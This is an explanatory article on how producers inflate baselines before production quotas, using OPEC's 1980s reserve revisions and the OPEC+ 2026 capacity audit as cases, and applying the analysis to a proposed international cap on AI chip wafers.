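# Baseline gaming and capacity races before production quotas, and what they imply for a cap on AI chip wafers

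## How quotas tied to past output reward a larger baseline

Baseline gaming is the practice of enlarging a production record to obtain a larger quota under a coming limit. It can arise wherever a government, treaty body or cartel limits the total amount of a good and divides that total among existing producers according to what each made, could make or held in the past. A producer who expects such a division has a reason to expand before it happens, sometimes even at a loss. When several producers reason this way at once, the result is a pre-cap race, in which output or capacity rises while the authorities are preparing to restrain it.

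Oil exporters, cement makers, refrigerant manufacturers, fishing fleets and European industrial firms have all worked under limits of this type. Governments would face the same problem if they agreed to limit production of AI chips, a measure that has so far only been proposed.

### Caps, quotas and baselines

A cap is a limit on the total that all producers together may make, sell, catch or emit. A quota is the amount allowed to one producer under the cap. Authorities often start from the producers' own records when they split the total. The baseline is the recorded figure, which may be for output, capacity, reserves, catch or emissions, that the authority uses to calculate a producer's quota. The reference period is the year or years whose record counts towards the baseline. Many schemes also have a cutoff date, which US fisheries call a control date, after which new output or capacity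 no longer counts.

Grandfathering means giving quotas free to existing producers in proportion to their past output. Negotiators like it because the output figures usually exist already, and because firms that keep roughly what they have are less likely to fight the cap. Under an auction, producers must instead buy their quotas, and past output gives them no claim to any. Some grandfathered schemes add updating, in which the authority later recalculates quotas from more recent output. Producing more now then earns a larger quota later, so producers always have some reason to expand.

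A quota is valuable because the cap limits supply and raises the price. Suppose a good costs $60 to make and sells for $60, and a cap then pushes the price up to $90. Whoever holds the right to make one unit now earns an extra $30. Economists call this extra profit the quota rent, and producers seek larger baselines to get more of it.

For AI chips, a quota could be counted in wafers, the silicon discs on which a plant makes many chips at once. The usual measure of a chip plant's volume is wafer starts, the number of wafers entering production in a period. TSMC of Taiwan is the dominant foundry, meaning a company that makes chips designed by others. Its actual or would-be rivals at the leading edge are Samsung of South Korea, Intel of the United States and the newcomer Rapidus of Japan. An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Making one from a finished wafer takes a further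 stage, advanced packaging, which joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory from other suppliers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors for AI at around 90 percent and trace most AI chips to a family of processes that probably only two or three plants can run. An AI wafer cap here means a hypothetical international ceiling on the wafers made into AI accelerators.

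### The sharing rule

Under plain grandfathering with a fixed cap, the quota of producer i is

q_i = K × b_i / B

where K is the cap, b_i is the producer's baseline and B is the sum of all baselines. The ratio b_i / B is the producer's share, s_i. If K equals B, all producers may carry on at their recorded level. If K is half of B, each gets half of its baseline.

Suppose producer i adds one unit to its baseline while the others stand still. The new unit earns quota at the going rate, K/B. But B has grown too, and this lowers the rate for every unit of baseline, including those that producer i already had. The derivative of q_i with respect to b_i contains both effects:

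K/B − K × b_i / B² = (K/B)(1 − s_i)

The gain therefore shrinks as the producer's share grows. A dominant producer that raises the total baseline mostly dilutes its own claim, and a monopolist, with a share of 1, gains nothing.

To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose the cap is 100 and three producers have baselines of 90, 7 and 3. These numbers are invented. The lopsided shares resemble those in advanced chipmaking, but the 7 and the 3 don't represent particular companies.

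| Producer | Baseline and starting quota | Quota gained per extra unit of baseline | Quota after the smallest adds 10 | Quota after the largest responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 90 | 0.10 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.93 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Smallest | 3 | 0.97 | 11.8 | 6.5 |

Because K is fixed, any quota one producer gains comes out of its rivals' quotas, in proportion to their shares. At the starting point, the smallest producer gains quota at a rate of 0.97 units per extra unit of baseline, of which the largest producer loses 0.90 and the middle one 0.07. Larger additions bring slightly less quota per unit, because each added unit dilutes the ones before it. Ten more units of baseline raise the smallest producer's quota by 8.8 units, from 3 to 11.8.

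The largest producer's quota meanwhile falls to 81.8, although its baseline has not changed. To hold 90% of the total, it needs nine times its rivals' combined baseline. They now have 20 units, so it needs 180, which means adding 90 units to offset the 10 that were added. Even after that response, the smallest producer has more than twice the quota it started with, while the middle producer, which did not add to its baseline, has lost half. If all three had doubled their baselines, they would have spent the money and ended up with the same quotas.

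Comparing equal increases in units makes the small producer's advantage look larger, since ten units would more than quadruple its baseline but add only 11% to the leader's. With equal percentage growth, the largest producer gains more: a 1% larger baseline brings it about 0.09 units of quota, against about 0.03 for the smallest. Which comparison matters depends on what limits expansion. Small producers have a much stronger motive to expand if the limit is the cost of each added unit, but their advantage is far less clear if the limit is how fast an organisation can grow from its present size.

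### When the cap itself depends on the record

An authority may instead give each producer a fixed fraction of its own baseline:

q_i = a × b_i

Under this rule, the permitted total is a × B, so it depends on the baselines and isn't fixed in advance. An extra unit of baseline raises any producer's quota by a, whatever its share, and leaves the other quotas unchanged. With a at 0.8, the three producers in the example start with quotas of 72, 5.6 and 2.4, a total of 80. If the smallest adds 10 to its baseline, its quota rises to 10.4, its rivals' quotas stay the same, and the permitted total rises to 88.

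Under a fixed cap, one producer's inflated baseline shrinks the other producers' quotas, so they have a reason to challenge its figures. They don't have that reason when each quota is a fixed fraction of the producer's own baseline, because the inflated baseline then raises the total allowed output and harms whatever the cap was meant to protect.

In an intermediate case, delegates may settle K only after they have seen the producers' figures, and may set it higher when those figures are higher. If K rises by m for each unit added to B, the gain from one more unit of baseline becomes m × s_i + (K/B)(1 − s_i). With m at 0.5 in the example, the smallest producer's gain rises only from 0.97 to 0.985, but the largest producer's rises from 0.10 to 0.55. A dominant firm that can gain little by increasing its share may still want a larger baseline, because that raises the total.

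### When inflation pays

Establishing a larger baseline costs something, and the quota that it earns lies in the future. Let C be the present value of the cost of keeping the baseline one unit higher through the reference period. Let V be the present value of the quota rent on one unit over the life of the cap, and let p be the probability that the cap arrives and that this reference period counts. With a fixed cap, one more unit of baseline pays when

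C < p × (K/B)(1 − s_i) × V

C depends on how the authority calculates the baseline. A producer must make the extra unit in each year if the authority averages three years, but only once if it uses the best year. C also includes the revenue the producer loses on its other sales if the extra supply lowers the price. This loss is greatest for the largest seller, which strengthens the asymmetry already in the formula.

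At the earlier prices, a good normally costs $60 to make and sells for $60, but a rushed extra unit costs $100, so the producer loses $40 on it in each year of a two-year reference period. The cap then creates a rent of $30 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the losses (C) is about $69 and that of the rent (V) is about $152. If the producers put the chance of a cap at 50%, the expected value of one more unit of baseline is about $74 for the smallest producer, $71 for the middle one and $8 for the largest. Only the first two values exceed the $69 cost, so the two smaller producers inflate their baselines and the largest does not.

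How far producers expand depends heavily on what they believe about the cap. If its rivals stood still, the smallest producer would stop after about three extra units, because dilution would by then have eliminated the margin. If the cap were certain, it would continue to about 46. The second figure is a theoretical extreme, since no real factory could expand fifteenfold at a constant cost per unit. Still, if a cap becomes modestly more credible, the baseline worth building can grow much larger, so the negotiation period deserves as much attention as the resulting rules.

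When rivals also raise their baselines, each unit of baseline earns less quota. Once B has doubled to 200 under a cap of 100, each unit earns half as much quota as it did originally. This slows the race somewhat, but a producer that stayed out still loses quota as B grows.

C need not be positive. In a booming market, a producer can sell an extra unit at a profit and gain the larger baseline at no extra cost. AI chips were in roughly that condition in 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing capacity, with demand outpacing supply chains that take years to expand. If so, a chipmaker able to add AI wafers quickly would probably do it whether or not it expected a cap. The prospect of quotas would then mainly affect marginal decisions, such as whether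 to build a plant that looked too risky on sales alone. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish baseline gaming from ordinary growth.

### Output, capacity and claims

Producers can raise a baseline in three ways, which differ in their cost and lasting effects. The most direct is to produce more during the reference period, as when a crew goes out fishing to build up catch history before quotas arrive. The extra expense ends with the reference period, but by then the goods have been made, the fish caught and the emissions released. If the cap is meant to limit a stock that builds up over time, this kind of gaming sets the policy back by adding to that stock before the cap begins.

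If the baseline measures what a producer could make, a producer can earn quota by building an extra production line, even if the line stands idle and the producer never intends to run it at full rate. Building real capacity costs more at the outset than overstating it, but the line is still there once the cap is in force. Its owner then has a reason to press for a looser cap and can exceed the existing one at short notice.

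Mere claims cost the producer least. It reports a higher figure with nothing physical behind it, so C includes only the paperwork and the risk of getting caught. OPEC's reserve revisions in the 1980s are the best-known suspected case. Good audits and large penalties limit such claims, but they do little to restrain real output or real capacity, which will pass any honest inspection. A company might also combine real capacity with a false claim by building half a factory and reporting the capacity of a whole one.

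Stockpiling differs from all of these because it means buying or producing ahead of a limit in expectation of scarcity, whether or not doing so earns quota. Customers can stockpile as well as producers, even though they have no baseline to inflate. If the authority announced that it would auction all quotas, producers would no longer have a reason to game their baselines, because past output would not count, but the reason to stockpile would be as strong as before.

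Timing provides a second clue. Output meant only to build a baseline should fall back at the cutoff date, whereas stockpiling should continue until the limit takes effect. Often, though, the two dates are close together, or one burst of production serves both purposes, as when a manufacturer runs its plants at full capacity while its customers fill their warehouses. A jump in output before a limit is therefore weak evidence of baseline gaming unless something else, such as the timing or the producer's own documents, supports that explanation.

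### Proposals to limit AI chip production

The clearest proposal for a ceiling on AI chip output is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that works to prevent the creation of AI far more capable than humans. In it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale AI training and monitor the chips that make it possible. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from fabrication to installation in declared data centres, and factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 of the article would let the agreement's governing council impose "limits on total annual production of AI chips".

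The limit's stated purpose is to keep any country from building up so much production capacity, or so many chips, that it could leave the agreement and quickly develop superintelligence. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. Article VI contains no rule for dividing the total among chipmakers, so grandfathering is one of several options. The article refers to chips and does not specify wafers as the unit.

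Two features of the draft are still relevant to a race, though Scher and colleagues do not draw this inference. A total based on the need for replacements depends on how many chips are already in use, so chips made before the agreement could raise the output permitted after it, much as a larger B raises K in the intermediate case above. The draft also requires the council's consensus for any transfer of chipmaking equipment between member states. That would slow a race to add capacity once the agreement was in force, but the race would be most likely earlier, while governments were still negotiating.

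Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible, but they prefer to let production continue because of the benefits of permitted uses. The AI researcher David Krueger goes further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), proposing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Under a cap of zero, there would be no quotas to share, so producers would gain nothing from a larger baseline, but buyers would have a stronger reason to stockpile than under any other cap.

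Most other proposals target a different stage of the supply chain. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would mainly ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power, though its title suggests a limit on hardware. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March to halt construction of new data centres. It would also ban exports of AI chips to certain countries, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Both measures could reduce chip purchases without assigning any chipmaker a quota.

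In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with a broader bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a prohibition on superintelligent AI, a pause in advanced AI development, a new federal agency, and a policy of seeking international agreements and export controls, but no limit on chip output. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar was speaking of a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI, which also concerns what developers do with chips.

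Calls from within the AI industry for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026 had a similar focus. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI models. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and Hsiao (2026) noted in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei had conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach. In October, Salib (2026) suggested in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Washington threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual agreement on pacing.

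As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government is negotiating a ceiling on chip production, although governments have been talking about AI. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that an earlier round of talks between Trump and President Xi Jinping ended with nothing signed. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that by mid-October the US and China had made progress on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Chipmakers therefore have no announced reference period to aim at, and p in the payoff condition is currently low.

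## OPEC's reserve revisions in the 1980s

For much of the 1980s, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) looked for a permanent way to divide a limit on its output among its members. The thirteen members already had quotas, so a new baseline for setting them was a far more immediate prospect than it is for chipmakers now. One candidate was proved reserves, the oil that a country can expect with reasonable certainty to recover from known fields under existing economic and operating conditions. Several members sharply raised their stated reserves in those years, and some tripled them. Many analysts concluded that they did so to obtain larger quotas, and some accounts add that OPEC calculated quotas from reserves. The motive is plausible, but there is no sign that OPEC ever adopted such a rule.

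### From quotas to a search for a formula

OPEC's members produced 30.9 million barrels a day in 1979 and only 17.7 million in 1983, according to the CIA's *OPEC Handbook Statistical Annex* (1986). In March 1982, with demand shrinking and prices falling, they agreed on a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day and a quota for each member, as the petroleum engineer Rafael Sandrea recounts in Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003). According to the oil analyst Fareed Mohamedi, writing for MERIP, a publisher on Middle Eastern affairs, ministers estimated world demand, subtracted the supply they expected from other countries, and divided the remainder among themselves.

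OPEC's members set their quotas by bargaining, and those that exceeded their quotas often received larger ones. The first quotas, listed in OPEC's *Annual Statistical Bulletin* (2015), allowed Iran 1.2 million barrels a day. Iran produced 2.4 million in 1982, by the CIA's figures, and in April 1983 its quota rose to 2.4 million. Libya had a quota of 750,000, produced about 1.14 million, and then received a quota of 1.1 million. Kuwait was an exception, because its quota rose after it had produced less than it was allowed. Saudi Arabia's quota fell from 7.15 million to 5 million, which made the other members' increases possible.

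By 1984 Saudi output was less than half its 1980 level. Early in 1986 the Saudi government stopped defending the official price and tried to sell more oil instead. According to Mohamedi, the average price fell from $28 a barrel in 1985 to $14 in 1986. In August ministers reached a two-month interim agreement, and in October they met in Geneva to negotiate a more durable one.

Kuwait, with Saudi backing, refused to let the meeting simply extend the interim quotas. NZPA-Reuter's *Oil's big two want quotas up*, a dispatch of October 1986, explains that ministers hoped a formula giving each country a fixed percentage of the total would let them raise or lower the ceiling with demand without reopening the argument over shares.

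### The criteria of 1986

OPEC studied eight criteria that year, according to Sandrea, who also summarises the members' objections to each.

| Criterion | Objection |
|---|---|
| Reserves | Many members treated them as a state secret, and a discovery could suddenly shift the shares |
| Production capacity | It favours countries rich enough to keep capacity idle |
| Historical share of production | It encourages members to pump more when demand is high |
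| Domestic oil consumption | The figures may be hard to obtain |
| Production costs | Uniform treatment is difficult |
| Dependence on oil exports | It would give everyone similar quotas |
| Population | Populous countries might get more quota than they could use |
| External debt | It would reward financial mismanagement |

The objections to capacity and past production show that members understood how baselines could be gamed. Sandrea's summary mentions secrecy and sudden discoveries as problems with reserves, but not the simplest problem, that a government could announce a higher number.

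The Press's dispatch from Geneva, *Consensus eludes oil exporters* (1986), gives a slightly different list. It reports that a committee of experts had cut some 23 possible criteria to about six: reserves, capacity, past production, population, domestic consumption and production costs. Ten days into the conference, ministers still could not agree on how to define the criteria and had not begun to decide how to weight them. On 22 October all thirteen delegations signed a resolution extending the interim accord to the end of the year, according to MEES's *Text of OPEC Resolution on Geneva Agreement* (1986).

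OPEC continued to work on how to allocate quotas. NYU Libraries' *Minutes of OPEC meetings, 1986*, a catalogue of OPEC papers, lists an October report by the Secretariat on allocation criteria, a December report by a ministerial committee on quotas, and a file of letters, telexes and statistics that members submitted to support their positions. Governments were therefore submitting numbers to justify their quota claims while nobody knew which numbers would determine the quotas.

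### How far stated reserves rose

Ali Hussain, an economist who worked at OPEC from 1981 to 1986, lists five reserve increases in *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). They total 237 billion barrels over five years. The starting figures in the table below, and Kuwait's later figure, come from the CIA annex, which reproduces an Oil & Gas Journal series. The other later figures come from Hussain.

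| Member | Before (billion barrels) | After (billion barrels) | Ratio | Year of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 63.9 (1984) | 90.0 (1985) | 1.4 | 1984 or 1985 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32.4 (1985) | 98.1 (1987) | 3.0 | 1986 |
| Iran | 48.5 (1985) | 92.9 (1986) | 1.9 | 1986 |
| Iraq | 44.5 (1985) | 100.0 (1987) | 2.2 | 1987 or 1988 |
| Saudi Arabia | 169.0 (1985) | about 261 (1991) | 1.5 | 1988 or 1990 |
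| Venezuela | 25.8 (1985) | 77.2 (average for 1999–2003) | 3.0 | uncertain |

Sources differ on when each country raised its reserve figures. Hussain puts Kuwait's jump in 1984, Iraq's in 1987 and Saudi Arabia's in 1988. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which uses US government data, puts them in 1985, 1988 and 1990. The one-year gaps for Kuwait and Iraq could reflect whether compilers date a figure to the start or the end of a year, but the two-year Saudi gap is too wide for that.

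The sources also disagree on the size of the increases. Hussain gives increases of 34 billion barrels for Iran and 28 billion for Iraq, which imply starting points of about 59 and 72 billion, well above the CIA's figures for 1985. Part of the rise must therefore have entered his series earlier or in smaller steps. Venezuela is the least certain case. Sandrea includes it among the countries that raised their figures about threefold, but its total depends on how much of the Orinoco Belt's extra-heavy oil it counts. By 2014 OPEC listed 300 billion barrels for Venezuela, the most of any member.

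International tables are a weaker independent check than they seem. Our World in Data's *Oil proved reserves* (2025) draws on official sources and the OPEC Secretariat, among others, and its Orinoco figures are based on the Secretariat and government announcements. KAPSARC's *Oil proved reserves 1980 2015* reproduces a caveat from the oil company BP that the figures in BP's own series do not necessarily meet the standards companies must follow in reporting reserves.

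### The evidence for a quota motive

The timing of the revisions fits Sandrea's explanation that governments raised their "book" reserves to position themselves for a quota system. Kuwait raised its reserve figure at about the time OPEC cut Kuwait's quota from 1.05 million to 900,000 barrels a day, in November 1984. The UAE and Iran followed in the year when experts were studying reserves as a criterion for quotas, and Iraq raised its figure soon after.

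No matching discoveries accompanied the reserve increases, according to *The Geography of Transport Systems*, and oil prices were falling, which ordinarily makes less oil worth recovering. OPEC's production capacity was also shrinking. A study for the US Department of Energy, described in the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*, put capacity at about 25 million barrels a day, down from a peak of 39 million, and attributed the decline partly to cutbacks in exploration and development. It is odd that the largest additions to reserves in the group's history came amid such cutbacks.

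The new totals also look negotiated. Before the increases, the stated reserves of Kuwait, the UAE, Iran and Iraq ranged from 32 to 64 billion barrels. By the early 1990s, all four were between 92.9 and 100 billion. There is no obvious geological reason for four countries with different fields to converge like this, but it could easily have happened if their governments refused to rank below their neighbours.

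After the jumps, reported reserves hardly changed. Iraq reported exactly 100 billion barrels from 1987 to 1995 while producing 4.3 billion, by Hussain's count. The UAE reported 98.1 billion over the same years while producing 6.7 billion, and then 97.8 billion from 1996, which OPEC's tables still listed for 2014. Kuwait reported 96.5 billion from 1991 to 2002 while producing 7.8 billion. For these figures to be accurate, new additions would have had to match production almost exactly each year.

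### Was the oil there?

The revised figures could still have been more accurate than the old ones. Foreign companies ran most of the Gulf's oilfields until governments took control, largely in the 1970s. These companies had little reason to publish high estimates of oil that host governments might tax more heavily or seize, and they needed to prove only enough reserves to plan their next investments. If they did understate reserves, the national oil companies were correcting the figures, and the quota talks affected at most the timing of the revisions.

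Older data give this view some support. The CIA annex shows Kuwait's reserves at 62 billion barrels in 1960 and 63.9 billion in 1984, although the country produced about 17 billion barrels in between. Saudi Arabia's figure rose from 77 to 140 billion between 1969 and 1970, more than a decade before OPEC had quotas. Algeria's rose from 12 to 47 billion in 1973 and fell to under 8 billion a year later. Long flat stretches and sudden jumps were evidently common in these statistics before countries could gain quota from them.

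Kuwait may also have changed its definition of reserves from the oil that remained to all the oil ever found. It had produced 21.7 billion barrels by the end of 1984, so this change would have raised its figure from 63.9 billion to about 86 billion, close to the 90 billion it announced. A total defined this way would also stay flat as production continued. This explanation is based only on arithmetic, and no document supports it.

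Outside estimates support some countries' figures better than others. In a comparison by Bill Kovarik, the US Geological Survey's estimates of identified reserves are lower than industry figures by about 2% for Saudi Arabia, 11% for Kuwait, 19% for Iraq and 23% for Iran. The trade magazine World Oil (2001) put the reserves of Abu Dhabi, which holds nearly all of the UAE's oil, at about 62 billion barrels. That is a third below the official national total and nearly twice the figure before the jump.

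Two later disclosures support opposite conclusions. In 2019, the year of its share sale, the state company Saudi Aramco published the result of an audit by the consultants DeGolyer and MacNaughton, who put reserves in its concession area at about 263 billion barrels, slightly more than the company's own figure. Aramco chose and paid the auditors. They also had the benefit of three more decades of drilling and technology, so the audit can't show what the Saudi government knew in 1988. Still, the audit makes the higher 1988 figure hard to dismiss as an invention.

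In January 2006 the newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly reported that internal Kuwaiti records showed reserves of about 48 billion barrels, only half of them proven. The official total at the time was about 99 billion. The leaked total is much closer to the 63.9 billion Kuwait reported before the revision, minus the oil produced since, than to the revised figure. Kuwait did not lower its official number, and OPEC's tables listed its reserves as 101.5 billion barrels for 2014.

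On this evidence, the Saudi increase probably reflected real oil, whatever prompted the announcement, while Kuwait's looks doubtful. For the UAE, Iraq and Iran, the outside estimates lie between the old and new figures.

### No reserve formula

Accounts of the episode often describe quotas as based on reserves. *The Geography of Transport Systems* calls quotas "a function of reported reserves". Hussain writes more cautiously that reserves partly determined a country's quota, and Tippee (2010) writes in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* that OPEC often calibrated quotas to reserves.

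OPEC's later discussions do not suggest that it had a rule for allocating quotas. Sandrea writes that the objections to the eight criteria proved overwhelming and the matter stayed unresolved. Two years after the Geneva conference, MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) reported that attempts at a "scientific" formula had failed over which factors should weigh most. The Secretariat was still making proposals the following year, and one option, described in MEES's *OPEC Secretariat Proposal for Quota Allocation* (1989), was to share future increases according to spare production capacity. Ministers took up a version of that idea when they raised their price target to $21 in July 1990, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC JACKS UP PRICE TARGET, OIL FLOW QUOTA* reports.

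In 1993 ministers revised the quotas again. Sandrea describes the result as a compromise based on historical production, adjusted towards each member's current capacity. Those shares were still in force ten years later. In February 2003 OPEC held a workshop on how to assign quotas, where the consultant John Gault presented the paper that became *Allocation Of OPEC Quotas* (2003).

Reserves might still have influenced quotas informally. Al‐Osaimy and Yahyai (2003), in *The importance of weighted variables to OPEC's production quota allocation*, regressed quotas from 1982 to 2001 on six national characteristics to find out which ones OPEC's bargains had in effect rewarded. The estimated weights changed with the period they chose, whereas a standing formula would have produced steadier ones. Reserves were one of several bargaining arguments, and a government could use whichever suited it.

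### Whether the larger figures paid

If members could get larger quotas by stating higher reserves, the quotas of those that did so should have risen relative to the others'. The next table compares quotas under the November 1984 agreement with those of early 1989, after most of the reserve increases. It covers the eleven members in OPEC's bulletin, which omits Indonesia and Gabon. Quotas are in thousands of barrels a day.

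| Member | Quota, Nov 1984–Aug 1986 | Share | Quota, Jan–Jun 1989 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 4,353 | 29.7% | 4,524 | 26.5% |
| Iran | 2,300 | 15.7% | 2,640 | 15.4% |
| Iraq | 1,200 | 8.2% | 2,640 | 15.4% |
| Venezuela | 1,555 | 10.6% | 1,636 | 9.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | 950 | 6.5% | 988 | 5.8% |
| Kuwait | 900 | 6.1% | 1,037 | 6.1% |
| Algeria, Ecuador, Libya, Nigeria and Qatar | 3,416 | 23.3% | 3,629 | 21.2% |

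Of the six members that raised their stated reserves, only Iraq gained quota share. The UAE lost share despite tripling its stated reserves. In the summer of 1986, Iraq demanded the same quota as Iran, with which it was at war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Fails to Agree on Voluntary Output Cuts*. By 1989, after the ceasefire, the two had identical quotas. Excluding Iraq's quota from the total, the other five members held 74.6% before the increases and 74.9% after.

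Kuwait's reserves may have helped it argue for a higher quota, most plausibly at the end of 1986, when it held out in Geneva and its quota rose in two steps from 900,000 to 999,000 barrels a day. But the new quota was the same as Libya's, and the two quotas stayed equal until the end of 1989, although Kuwait claimed more than four times Libya's reserves.

Kuwait and the UAE gained more in 1990, when their quotas each reached 1.5 million barrels a day. Both had been exceeding their quotas, by about a million barrels a day combined, according to Mohamedi. Their gains look more like those of Iran and Libya in 1983, when OPEC raised quotas towards what members were already pumping, than like a reward for reserves announced years earlier. OPEC also agreed the UAE's increase at a July meeting where Iraq, with 30,000 troops on the Kuwaiti border, largely dictated the terms.

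Saudi Arabia secured a promise of about a quarter of OPEC's output after it flooded the market in 1986, two years before the date Hussain gives for its reserve increase. From late 1984 to August 1990, the Saudi and Nigerian quotas each grew by 24%, while the ceiling for all members rose by about 41%. The quota tables show no visible gain from raising reserves, though they can't rule out that some of these countries might have lost share had they left their reserves alone.

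### Claims that cost nothing

Raising a reserve claim could be worthwhile for a government even if it was unlikely to pay off. Suppose, for illustration, that OPEC had given reserves one-eighth of the weight in dividing the 1984 ceiling of 16 million barrels a day. On the CIA's figures, Kuwait's increase to 90 billion barrels would have lifted its share of OPEC's reserves from 14% to 19% if no other member had raised its own figure in response. Kuwait's quota would have risen by about 94,000 barrels a day, worth some $480 million a year at $14 a barrel, before production costs. Because the announcement cost almost nothing, even a 1% chance of such a rule would have justified it.

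Rivals could respond at once because they too could raise their stated reserves with little effort. Kuwait, the first to raise its figure, held about 18% of the five Gulf members' stated reserves before the increases and 15% after all five had raised theirs. It would therefore have ended up worse off under a rule based on reserves. Saudi Arabia's share also fell, from 47% to 40%, even though it added the most barrels.

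Sandrea judged in 2003 that manipulation had made reserves worthless as a measure for any quota system. Members continued to raise their figures after that. In October 2010, Iraq raised its stated reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels. It had no quota at the time, and other members expected to make room for its growing output. Within days, Iran raised its own figure from 138 to 150 billion, as Tippee reported.

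Penalizing false claims would have required someone with access to the fields, and members that treated reserves as a state secret were unlikely to allow that. Sandrea proposed basing quotas on production capacity instead of reserves, because a country can demonstrate its capacity. At least once a year, each member would produce at its maximum for 30 days while an oversight committee monitored it. OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia, turned to outside assessment of its members' capacity in 2026.

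## OPEC+ capacity claims and the 2026 audit

OPEC+ has coordinated the output of OPEC's members, Russia and other oil exporters since 2016. In November 2025 its members agreed to have outside consultants estimate how much oil each country could produce, and to use the estimates to guide the quotas for 2027. Governments would no longer supply the figures themselves, as they had when they stated their reserves in the 1980s. Twelve months later the United Arab Emirates had left, Iraq and Kazakhstan disputed their estimates, and the alliance put off the decision until June 2027.

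### Cuts measured from a baseline

OPEC+ usually sets its policy as a cut, and each member's quota is its baseline minus its share of that cut. According to PE Media Network, an energy publisher, the baseline for most members in recent years was their output in October 2018, a month of relatively high production. Members could no longer change their 2018 output by the time OPEC+ applied this baseline to the deep cuts of 2020, so it was hard to game. But the baseline became outdated. Natural decline can reduce a country's output by as much as 8% a year, and many members could no longer return to their 2018 levels when demand recovered from the pandemic.

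With an outdated baseline, a country can promise a cut without making one. PE Media Network gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day that can physically produce only 1.8 million. It can agree to cut 100,000 barrels a day and still pump all it can, because its quota of 1.9 million exceeds its capacity.

A country that has invested in new wells has the opposite problem. Suppose, for illustration, that it can produce 4 million barrels a day but has a baseline of 3.2 million. A 10% cut gives it a quota of 2.88 million and leaves 28% of its capacity idle. It has paid for wells that earn nothing, and any further wells will also sit idle unless its baseline rises.

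The UAE was in this position in 2021, when it held up an OPEC+ agreement to demand a higher baseline. Press reports put its existing baseline at about 3.17 million barrels a day and its request at 3.8 million. The settlement gave it 3.5 million from May 2022, just over half of the increase it wanted. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines in the settlement, so the UAE gained less relative to them.

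In June 2023 the UAE and several other members won further increases by pointing to recent investment. At the same meeting, OPEC+ cut the baselines of members with declining output, including Nigeria and Angola. That December Angola decided to leave OPEC, and it was out by 1 January 2024. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) attributes its departure to an earlier, contentious attempt to assess capacity, which left Angola with a lower target than it had requested.

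A country might fight for a quota it could barely fill because it loses nothing by holding a spare margin, and the margin lets its government tell investors that they will be able to sell the oil from any new field. Business Recorder's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* notes that some governments also find it politically hard to accept a lower official capacity.

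### The mechanism of November 2025

OPEC+ had planned since late 2024 to have three external sources assess capacity by November 2026, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ retains 3.6 mil b/d of group-wide cuts through 2026* (2025). In May 2025 ministers told OPEC's Secretariat to design a mechanism for the assessment. The news site investingLive, citing one unnamed source, reported at the time that members would use their 2025 output as the baseline for 2027.

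Ministers did not announce any such rule, and it would have been easy to game, since seven months of the year remained. It would also have favoured members that were already exceeding their quotas. S&P Global counted seven members that had overproduced since the start of 2024 and owed compensatory cuts. Iraq and Kazakhstan missed their compensation targets most persistently.

On 30 November 2025 ministers approved a mechanism to measure capacity instead. Maximum sustainable capacity is the average daily output of crude oil that a country can reach within 90 days and then hold for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. The 90-day limit excludes oil that would need years of construction, and the full-year requirement excludes output that a field can reach only briefly. The definition is stricter than the 30-day production test that Sandrea proposed in 2003, but harder to check by observation.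 No member has to pump at its maximum for a year to prove the figure, so the consultants have to estimate it.

Consultants were to assess members' production capacity between January and September 2026. OPEC+ chose DeGolyer and MacNaughton, the Dallas firm that had audited Saudi Aramco's reserves, for 19 of the 22 members. According to PE Media Network, the firm was to examine the condition and age of wells, the programmes that maintain reservoir pressure, approved projects and drilling schedules. As a field ages, its wells bring up more water with the oil, so the consultants could find that capacity had fallen even where plenty of oil remained underground.

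Russia, Venezuela and Iran, all under US sanctions, objected to an American firm assessing their capacity. OPEC+ planned to appoint a firm from another country, probably India, for Russia and Venezuela. Iran chose to have its capacity inferred from its production. One OPEC+ source told Business Recorder that the group had been flexible with these three countries to reach an agreement.

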